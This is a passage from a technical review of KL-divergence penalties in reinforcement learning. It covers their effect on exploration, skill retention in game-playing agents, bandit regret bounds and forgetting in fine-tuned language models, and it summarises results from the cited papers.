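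Despite the advice in its title, the paper reports no run without a penalty, so it can't show that penalising the confident tokens is better than penalising nothing. The closest run used an exponent of 10,000, which would reduce the penalty on a token with a J of 0.999 to about 1/20,000 of its original size. Performance dropped sharply in that run, which hints that some penalty was useful.

A comparison with a smaller penalty on every token is also missing. A coefficient of 5 is 125 times the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the reward and the penalty were on the same scale, the odds of a correct answer could rise by only 22% (a factor of e^(1/5)) under the formula for the best policy. That would take a success rate of 69% to about 73%. A lower coefficient might have removed much of the problem without any weighting.

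The toy task separates the effect of the penalty from the limits of sampling. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49% of additions in which both numbers had eight digits, and 69% when one of them could be shorter. With 50 attempts in each batch, the samples included many correct answers, so a shortage of them can't explain why the probabilities fell back. On nine-digit numbers, the same model solved none of the test problems, and changing the penalty would not have given it a correct answer to learn from.

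The experiment can't show how often critical tokens occur in large models, or how much a small penalty matters in those models. Even in this task, critical tokens didn't explain every error. Models pretrained on longer numbers began with higher accuracy but soon stopped improving, and their remaining errors were mostly copying mistakes.

Large models seem to have a small set of decisive tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after reinforcement learning. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and loosens the clipping. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL and 83% with DAPO.

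The team then used the original model to generate answers to competition mathematics problems, but substituted the SimpleRL model's token where the two models' probabilities differed most. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Substituting the original model's tokens for about 5% of those in the SimpleRL model's answers erased the gain.

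Even where the probabilities had changed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three in over 90% of cases with SimpleRL and 80% with DAPO. Most of the useful changes therefore favoured tokens that were already plausible under the original model, for which the penalty is modest. DAPO also changed some choices where the original model had been confident, while SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain ones. DAPO has no KL penalty, but that may not explain the difference, because loosening the clipping alone produced a similar one in a smaller model.

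### When the reference is wrongly certain

Weighting by certainty works only if the reference becomes less certain where it is likely to be wrong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, by Rudner, Lu and colleagues, reports the opposite in robot control. The references were neural networks trained to imitate an expert. In each situation, such a network outputs a bell curve over possible actions. The curve's mean is the recommended action, and its variance measures how widely actions can spread around that mean. Away from the expert's demonstrations, where the network had learned nothing useful, the variance fell almost to zero.

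If the policy and the reference are bell curves with means μ and μ_ref and variances σ² and σ_ref², the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log( σ_ref / σ ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ_ref)² ] / (2σ_ref²) − 1/2

The reference's variance is in the denominator, which is why a given policy's divergence grows without limit as the reference becomes more certain. So does the pull on an action a towards the reference's recommendation, which is proportional to (a − μ_ref)/σ_ref². For a disagreement of 0.1, with both curves equally wide, the figures before multiplying by the penalty coefficient are:

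| Variance of the reference | KL divergence | Pull towards the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 100 |

Rudner and colleagues tested these three variances on simulated walking and running robots. They fixed the reference's mean at a function that achieved 60% of optimal performance, so only the variance differed between runs. As the variance shrank, the gradients (which set the size and direction of each update) grew enormously, and performance stalled or collapsed. At still smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the software to handle.

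Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards bad recommendations in unfamiliar situations. Using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, did help. In a door-opening task, the researchers gave several references the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own, and varied only the method of estimating uncertainty. The trained policies reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process but never exceeded 20% with neural-network estimates, even though the variance had a floor of about 0.01.

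In both the addition task and the robot tasks, the penalty for a departure grows as the reference gives it less probability, whether or not that low probability is justified. The effect is much milder in language models, where the penalty grows with the logarithm of a token's rarity. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 13β, only 3.4 times the penalty for raising it from 0.01. For the robots, cutting the reference's variance to a tenth made the penalty for the same departure ten times as large.

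The two remedies aren't interchangeable, because the Gaussian process corrects false certainty, while the weighting in the addition task relies on the reference's certainty being accurate. The weighting would therefore leave the penalty at almost full strength wherever the reference was confidently wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address overconfidence.

### When certainty marks something worth keeping

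A model can also be confident because it knows the answer. When it is nearly certain how to finish a common word or recall a familiar fact, it is usually right, and a developer may want the penalty to protect those choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) based their method, Archer, on this idea in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. Archer applies a KL penalty to the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each answer and none to the rest. Like *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), it treats the high-entropy tokens as the points where reasoning can branch.

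Archer's design is close to the weighted penalty in the addition task, but Liu and colleagues did include a run with no penalty. They varied the coefficient on the low-entropy tokens and measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| KL coefficient on low-entropy tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.001 | 29.4% |
| 0.005 | 26.2% |

Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its entropy fell quickly and its answers became repetitive. With the larger coefficient, it stayed closer to the original model and learned more slowly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also penalises low-entropy tokens more heavily, but does so to encourage exploration, on the grounds that those tokens are the most vulnerable to entropy collapse.

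The LiveCodeBench results support a small penalty on confident tokens, but they measure how well the model writes programs, not whether it kept its factual knowledge. Low entropy also doesn't show whether the model is stating a fact or making a confident mistake, and Liu and colleagues describe entropy as only a heuristic proxy for a token's role.

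## When keeping old skills makes exploration possible

In the addition task, the penalty seemed to undo progress at the tokens that mattered most. Research on games supports the opposite argument, that a penalty can help a learner explore. In a long task, a learner can discover what works at a late stage only if its existing skills get it that far. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It finishes about 35% of its attempts. If early training lowers that rate to 50%, it finishes about one attempt in a thousand and rarely sees the situations where it could learn something new. More generally, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists exploration near policies already known to be good among the benefits of a KL penalty.

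### How practice on one stage damages another

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) divides a task into CLOSE states, which the agent often visits from the start of fine-tuning, and FAR states, which it can reach only through the CLOSE ones. A pretrained agent may already behave well in the FAR states. As it practises on the CLOSE states, the updates change weights that also control its behaviour in the FAR ones. The agent isn't visiting the FAR states yet, so no reward corrects the damage.

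They show this with an agent that walks along a line to fetch an apple and then walks home. Its policy has only two adjustable numbers, w and b:

probability of stepping right = σ(w · o + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The observation o is −c on the way out and +c on the way home. Pretraining covers only the walk home, so the agent learns to go left. If c is small, it learns this mostly by lowering b, which affects both walks. To fetch the apple, it then has to raise b, which makes it go right on the way home too. The agent forgets more when the apple is further away, because it takes longer to reach the part it already knew.

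The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning did barely better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions in the last stage, but its success rate there was already zero. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a KL term measured on stored states from the last two stages, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time.

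### StarCraft and Minecraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, is an early large-scale example. It first learned to predict human players' actions from recorded games, then trained by reinforcement learning against a changing league of opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues added a KL penalty towards the human-imitating policy (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In their example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so reward discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed. The penalty keeps human strategies in use while the agent improves them.

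Vinyals and colleagues compared several uses of human data in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Elo is a rating of playing strength:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy statistics as well | 1,540 |

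Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the Elo rating 84 points above imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised it another 380. A 380-point Elo lead means winning about 90% of games. The penalty made the agent stronger, but the ratings don't measure which strategies it preserved, so the designers' explanation in terms of exploration remains an interpretation.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agent earned rewards for items along the way, from logs and planks to iron and diamonds.

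Video PreTraining (VPT) replaced the usual entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the pretrained policy, because training could erase skills before the agent had a chance to use them. For example, the network had seen Minecraft players smelt iron in a furnace, but it could not benefit from this until it had collected the materials and built the furnace. When the agent has no reason yet to prefer one action over another, an entropy bonus encourages random key presses, while the KL penalty encourages it to act like a human player.

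The formula puts the pretrained policy first, which makes it a forward KL in standard notation. The penalty coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, halving about every 1,400 iterations. Baker and colleagues found that a high coefficient kept the agent from optimising the reward properly and that a low one failed to protect its skills. The decay protected those skills strongly early in training and let the agent depart from human play later.

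The best agent, which had extra imitation training on early-game videos, reached a reward of about 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which together can earn a reward of at most 4.

The difference is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, and Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from the agent's lack of progress without testing the later skills directly. They also had to lower the learning rate in the run without the penalty, from 0.00002 to 0.000003, because at the higher rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. They suspect that the penalty allows faster learning by preventing large early changes to the policy. Some of its benefit may therefore come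 from more stable training, although both runs used PPO's clipping.

### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and the choice of states

Wołczyk and colleagues tested forgetting more directly. One of their tasks was NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. The pretrained network had imitated a rule-based bot and scored 5,218, but it rarely left the first level. They then fine-tuned it in several ways and evaluated each run on 1,000 games:

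| Training | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to important weights | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with KL on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with KL on the agent's own states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost almost everything the network had learned. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the states the agent visited roughly doubled the pretrained network's score. The penalty was not the only difference between these runs, because the researchers turned off a small entropy bonus when they used a retention method. They also started agents from saved games on the fourth level, so that they could test even agents that failed to get there on their own. Both KL methods consistently improved performance on that level.

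A KL penalty measured on the agent's own states doesn't protect skills needed in states the agent has yet to reach. NetHack contains a puzzle level called Sokoban, whose benefits come much later in the game. The agent didn't reach this level early in training, so the penalty didn't protect its ability to solve it. A KL penalty on stored states did better because the stored games included Sokoban, so the agent kept training on it.

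The problem was more serious in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then trained it to play from Room 1. Under ordinary fine-tuning, its success in Room 7 fell sharply before it reached that room. Success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent got there, but never returned to its original level. All the agents received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but this was not enough to prevent the loss.

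A KL penalty on stored states kept success in Room 7 stable and raised the overall score. Later in training, the agent also visited a wider variety of rooms than the agent without the penalty, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that retention can broaden exploration. Wołczyk and colleagues report that a KL penalty on the agent's own states "fails completely" in this game, but they give no scores for it. In the early rooms, this penalty pulled the agent towards the outputs of a network that had not been trained on those rooms.

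The standard penalty for language models is also computed on the learner's own samples, so the Montezuma result is a reason for caution about it. The comparison is inexact because Wołczyk and colleagues used forward KL, while the standard language-model penalty is reverse KL. The game results are therefore stronger evidence for retaining old skills than for any particular KL penalty.

### Language-model agents

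Language models now do many-step tasks too, such as searching the web or writing software. *EPO* (2025) notes that these tasks can run to more than 30 turns with a reward only at the end, so early actions affect everything that follows but get no immediate feedback. The argument from games should apply to such tasks. However, *EPO* controls the policy's entropy, so it doesn't test whether staying close to a pretrained model helps.

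*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained with PPO from the same base model under identical settings, except that one receives an intrinsic penalty 1/40 the size of the reward for success. That agent reduced its repeated observations much faster and covered a substantially larger part of the environment, but its success rate was higher only after the first 50 training steps. This sequence is consistent with the idea that an agent must reach new states before it can learn from them. However, the penalty is not a KL penalty and does not reward the agent for keeping old skills. A direct test would vary only the KL coefficient on a long task and measure the later skills from saved intermediate states, as the NetHack experiment did.

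### Regret and coverage

The games show an advantage in particular tasks. Theorists have separately studied whether a KL penalty can reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Much of this work concerns bandits, where the learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees a noisy reward. Regret is the learner's total shortfall over T rounds compared with following the best policy from the start. In a KL-regularised bandit, the best policy has the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty.

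*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that with the KL penalty, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best score can grow in proportion to 1/ε when ε is small enough. Earlier analyses gave 1/ε². Under the new bound, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as many samples, instead of a hundred.

This follows from the formula for the best policy π*, which implies that a policy π falls short of the penalised optimum by β · KL(π ‖ π*). Near π*, KL grows only quadratically. If two actions are equally likely under π*, a small error d in the estimated difference between their rewards reduces the penalised objective by only about d²/(8β). The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n samples, so this loss shrinks roughly as 1/n. Without the penalty, the best policy always chooses the action with the higher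 reward, so a small error can make the learner choose the wrong action and lose the whole difference in reward.

The faster rate depends on β. Getting within ε of the best penalised score takes roughly 1/(βε) samples, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, which is fewer than 1/ε² only if ε is smaller than β. At β = 0.001, the faster rate saves samples only when the learner has to get within about 0.001 of that score.

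*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that how fast regret grows depends on whether the penalty strength β is above or below about √(K/T), where K is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. Regret grows no faster than roughly (K/β) · log² T above this threshold, and roughly as √(KT) below it, as in an ordinary bandit. The paper's lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better in either case. With 4 actions and a million rounds, the threshold is β = 0.002. In simulations of that size, worst-case regret grew as √T without a penalty, but its growth slowed over time with one, especially at larger β.

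Their algorithm, KL-UCB, still adds an exploration bonus to each action's estimated reward, and the bonus is larger for actions it has tried only a few times. Zhao and colleagues show that data collected during training can help even without deliberate exploration, provided that the reference has good coverage. Coverage is how well the reference samples the actions the learner needs to know about. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, assumes a strict form of coverage in its theory, in which the reference gives every available action at least some minimum probability.

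The penalty can replace an exploration bonus because it keeps the policy random. Each new policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(estimated reward/β). If the estimates lie between 0 and 1, an action's probability cannot fall below its reference probability times e^(−1/β). The learner therefore keeps trying an action that looked bad because of a few unlucky results. This minimum is 37% of the reference probability at β = 1, but only about 1/22,000 at β = 0.1. Ji and colleagues cite a regret bound for an algorithm without a bonus that contains a factor of e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong.

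Poor coverage also increases the amount of data needed. In the bound that Ji and colleagues report for Zhao and colleagues' method, the number of samples is proportional to

C/β² + 1/(βε)

again leaving out slowly growing factors. C measures how poor the coverage is and can be arbitrarily large. The two terms are added, so poor coverage creates a large initial cost but does not make each later gain in precision more expensive.

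### A low regret can hide a better action

These results measure success against the penalised optimum, which may earn much less reward than the best available action. Suppose the reference chooses an action with a reward of 0.5 in 99% of rounds and an action with a reward of 1 in the other 1%. At β = 0.2, the best penalised policy chooses the better action only 11% of the time. A learner that follows this policy from the first round has zero regret under the penalised objective. Yet its average reward is about 0.555, so over a million rounds it earns about 445,000 less than if it always chose the better action.

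Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret might not have the best possible ordinary regret. They also point out that the 1/ε² limit still applies when KL methods are analysed by reward alone. The faster rate therefore doesn't mean that the penalty helps the learner find the highest-reward behaviour faster.

The reward lost depends on coverage and β. If the reference gives the best action probability p, the penalised optimum earns at most β · ln(1/p) less reward than always choosing that action, because always choosing it incurs a penalty of that amount and the penalised optimum scores at least as well once penalties are included. If p is 1 in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.28 at β = 0.04 and 0.007 at β = 0.001.

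A small β therefore keeps the target close to the highest reward, but it also weakens the theoretical advantages of the penalty. One response is to reduce the penalty during training, as in the Minecraft and NetHack experiments. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a related problem in language models, where the KL term can dominate later updates unless the developers reset the reference.

The bandit results don't explain why the game-playing agents forgot, because KL-UCB keeps a separate reward estimate for each action, so learning about one action doesn't damage its estimate of another. The theory supports using a reference policy with good coverage, and the games show why a neural network may need help to keep that coverage during a long task.

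### When retention helps

The case for retention is strongest when later stages depend on earlier skills and the reference already has most of the skills needed. A KL penalty can preserve a skill long enough for the agent to use it, but it can't supply one the reference almost never shows. In Minecraft, the agent trained with the penalty at first reached a reward of only about 13. It learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The agent got past this point when the pretrained model was given extra training to imitate early-game videos before reinforcement learning.

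The reference policy must also behave well in the states where the penalty applies. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can stop an agent from improving on a poor pretrained policy, and that it may be hard to identify which states need protection. In the addition task that Vassoyan and colleagues studied, the reference policy did not behave well at the critical tokens.

A trained policy may keep only some of the useful behaviours in a good reference. In *GEM-MPC*, Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026) study controllers that plan by simulating many possible sequences of movements. They argue that a policy trained with a reverse KL penalty explores well around the planner's choices but may concentrate on only some of the good ones. Their method therefore trains a second policy to copy the planner, uses both policies to propose movements, and carries out the plan with the higher estimated return.

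## Whether the penalty prevents forgetting

Unlike the KL term on stored states in the game experiments, the standard penalty for language models covers only the prompts in the current training run. Its defenders still credit it with preventing forgetting, the loss of performance on tasks the model could do before. The evidence is easy to misread because it mixes drift, which is how far the trained policy has moved from the reference, with two possible causes of low drift. One is an explicit KL penalty, and the other is on-policy training, in which the policy learns from answers it has just sampled.

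### Low drift without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning even when β is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They produced dozens of models under different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with GRPO. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks, which for the language models included general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on the unrelated tasks barely changed, while the supervised models' scores fell. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

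Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task. The strongest support comes from a toy experiment in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and was then trained further on the digits alone. A quadratic fit between forward KL on the digits and lost accuracy on the clothing had an R² of 0.96, so it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71.

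The toy task also let the researchers control the drift. Any even digit counts as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many policies score 100%. The researchers calculated which of these policies was closest to the original network and trained a network towards it with supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so low drift seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

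Reinforcement learning stays close to the reference policy because it reinforces answers the policy already gives. In the earlier mathematics example, a policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the 99-to-1 split between the familiar and new methods has a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The reference uses the new method in 1 answer in 1,000, so supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's worked examples that all used it would push the policy towards a reverse KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning would seldom sample the new method, so it would end near the policy with the 99-to-1 split. Sampling from the policy makes new behaviour hard to find, but it also helps to protect old behaviour.

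None of this shows what a penalty would do. In models trained without one, drift on the new task may just reflect how much training has changed the weights that old tasks also use. A penalty could reduce drift on the new task's prompts and still leave much of the change to those weights in place.

### Runs with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, removed the penalty as a test. They trained Qwen models and Meta's Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. They then measured accuracy on the other tasks, on mathematics problems and on two sets of safety prompts. The supervised models learned from answers written by a larger Llama model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points were:

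| Training task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. GRPO produced a similar balance of gains and losses with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. GRPO training on that task also caused Llama-3.1-8B's largest losses on other tasks, so the penalty may matter more when there is more forgetting to prevent.

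Two variants of supervised fine-tuning, neither with a KL penalty, suggest that on-policy data is the main reason models forget less. A model forgot a great deal when it learned from correct answers it had written before training began, but little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues about the value of on-policy data, but report that drift from the original model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

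The results are harder to interpret when a model learns several tasks in a row. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on seven visual question-answering tasks, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on a task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best level. With GRPO and a β of 0.01, it ended 2.3 points below. They also ran GRPO without the penalty:

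| Test | Original model | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), with reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE (objects in pictures), with reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, answering directly | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

The two GRPO versions ended half a point apart on the trained tasks. But without the penalty, training became unstable on three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The 59.5% therefore comes only from the attempts that worked. They conclude that the penalty mainly keeps training stable and does not directly prevent forgetting.

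That conclusion fits the trained tasks better than the general skills. POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in a picture. The model trained without the penalty scored 14 points lower than the one trained with it when reasoning before answering, but higher when answering directly. It seems to have kept the ability to recognise objects but become worse at reasoning about them. The penalty wasn't always enough to prevent losses, either. ReMax, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning despite using the same β.

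Lai and colleagues suggest that GRPO protects old skills because it makes no reward-based update when all the sampled answers to a question earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the given answer every time. However, when they removed the questions the model never answered correctly, forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, which we wouldn't expect from their explanation. Chen and colleagues found that REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, also caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, although it caused more than GRPO on instruction following.

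### Current prompts and old tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They point out that Lai and colleagues used datasets published two to seven years before the model. Its pretraining data may have included similar material, which would make those skills easier to keep. Their own sequence has five visual-reasoning tasks released in 2025: medical images, route-finding, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer image-and-text model, with GRPO, and trained the two smaller ones with a KL penalty as well, at a β of 0.04:

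| Model size and training | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no penalty | 55.90% | 44.29% | 11.61 |
| 2 billion, with penalty | 48.82% | 42.32% | 6.50 |
| 4 billion, no penalty | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.88 |
| 4 billion, with penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.52 |
| 8 billion, no penalty | 66.06% | 56.56% | 9.50 |

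Luo and colleagues say that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving final accuracy. Their tables give this only weak support. The penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 2.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues report no run with the penalty for the largest model.

The differences in the last column are more favourable to the penalty. At both model sizes, accuracy fell about 40% less with it. For the 4-billion-parameter model this looks like real retention, because the two versions had learned the tasks almost equally well. The smaller model had learned less with the penalty, so it had less accuracy to lose. On route-finding, its accuracy fell from 26% to 4% with the penalty and from 55% to 17% without it, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that it kept more of the skill.

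Even with the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on route-finding fell from 54% to 33%. Besides the novelty of the tasks, a higher learning rate may help explain why forgetting was so much worse here than in the earlier experiment. Luo and colleagues used a rate five times as high as Lai and colleagues did, which can make a model change more than it needs to.

Their own explanation is that developers measure the penalty on the wrong prompts. The KL term averages over prompts from the task the model is learning, but forgetting comes from changes in the model's answers to earlier tasks. For example, if a model that learned to answer questions about routes is now learning to answer questions about charts, keeping its chart answers close to the reference doesn't directly limit changes to its route answers. The penalty helps only if the tasks are similar enough that limiting changes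 on one also limits changes on the other.

They support this argument with a bound on forgetting:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √( H · D / 2 )

B is the range of possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the average KL(old policy ‖ new policy) per token, measured on the old policy's answers to prompts from the old task.

The proof starts from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. The average reward can't change by more than B times this distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is measured over whole answers. This KL is the sum of the divergences at each token, H · D.

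For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the whole-answer KL is 0.02, average accuracy on the old task can fall by at most 10 points. If the KL is 2, the bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Answers in these experiments could be 2,048 tokens long, and at that length, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 points would require an average drift of about 0.00001 nats per token. Low drift on old prompts is therefore enough to prevent forgetting, but a model with much higher drift might still forget very little.

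Luo and colleagues present Shenfeld and colleagues as partly crediting the KL penalty, although the GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* didn't use one. The two papers can still be reconciled. Drift on new prompts can help predict forgetting when training changes weights that the old and new tasks share, but limiting that drift doesn't guarantee that answers to old prompts stay the same.

### Protecting weights instead of answers

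Measuring drift on old tasks requires old prompts, which developers may have to discard for reasons of cost or privacy. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, estimates the drift from the model's weights instead. For small changes, the KL on an old task is roughly

½ · Σ F_k · (change in weight k)²

where F_k, part of the Fisher information, measures how strongly weight k affects the probabilities of the old answers. (The exact version also includes terms for pairs of weights.) Calculating F_k would again require old prompts, so CPO uses a cheaper substitute: how far each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. The reasoning is that weights with a strong effect on the answers tend to receive large updates.

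After each task, CPO expands its set of protected weights to include those that moved most. For the two larger models, it adds the top 2.5% in each block of weights. While the model learns later tasks, CPO penalises any change to the protected weights in proportion to the size of the change.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO ended with an average accuracy of 67.32%. The fairest comparison is with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that has no KL penalty and that CPO builds on. GSPO ended with 55.93%. Both methods averaged about 70% on each task just after learning it, but accuracy then fell by an average of 14.1 points with GSPO and 2.4 with CPO. The results were similar at 8 billion parameters. At 2 billion, CPO ended only about 4 points above GSPO, and its accuracy still fell by 11.5 points after learning.

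Protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave only 56.15%, so the choice of weights matters. But the theory doesn't fully explain why CPO works. The formula above implies a penalty on the square of each change, and a version of CPO with that penalty reached only 57.36%. A squared penalty pulls less on smaller changes, so many small changes can remain and add up. The version that worked pulls as hard on small changes as on large ones, and keeps most of the protected weights almost exactly where they were. Luo and colleagues confirmed that drift on the earlier tasks was much lower under CPO than under GSPO, as their argument requires.

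### The direction of the penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, focus on the direction of the KL penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The test questions came from the training domain (a dataset called Bird), from a different collection of databases (Spider) and from mathematics, which the training did not include:

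| Training | Bird, single attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

The number of attempts in the mathematics tests ranged from 8 to 64.

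Reverse KL recovered more than half of the loss in pass@16 on Bird but made no difference on Spider. The model trained with it did worse in mathematics than the model trained without a penalty, though results varied by test. It was 8 points behind on a set of olympiad problems but almost 3 points ahead on college mathematics.

Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL narrows the policy to a few kinds of solution. That can't fully explain the mathematics scores, because the SQL runs included no mathematics prompts on which to calculate a KL in either direction. The formula for the best policy also doesn't explain why reverse KL should preserve less variety than no penalty.

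To find out where the losses came from, they separated the test problems the original model solved within eight attempts from those it did not. The keep rate is the share of previously solved problems that the trained model still solves, and the exploration rate is the share of previously unsolved problems that it now solves.

The models trained without a penalty kept only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. This matters most on Spider, where the original model solved 90.9% of problems within eight attempts. A model that kept 85% of those would solve 77.3% of the test. Even if it also solved every problem the original had missed, it would reach only 86.4%, so exploration could not make up for the forgetting. Reverse KL had a high keep rate on Bird, but on Spider its rate fell to about the same level as GRPO's. This fits the argument that a penalty mainly protects behaviour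 on prompts like those in training.

Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), the method that Li and colleagues propose, changes both the direction of the KL and which prompts it applies to. Before training, the original model answers each prompt eight times. In the main Llama runs, a prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct. The runs in the table had 2,248 mastered prompts and 6,710 others. On the others, the model learns from the reward with no KL penalty. On the mastered prompts, training uses no reward, only a penalty for moving away from the original model, computed on stored correct answers.

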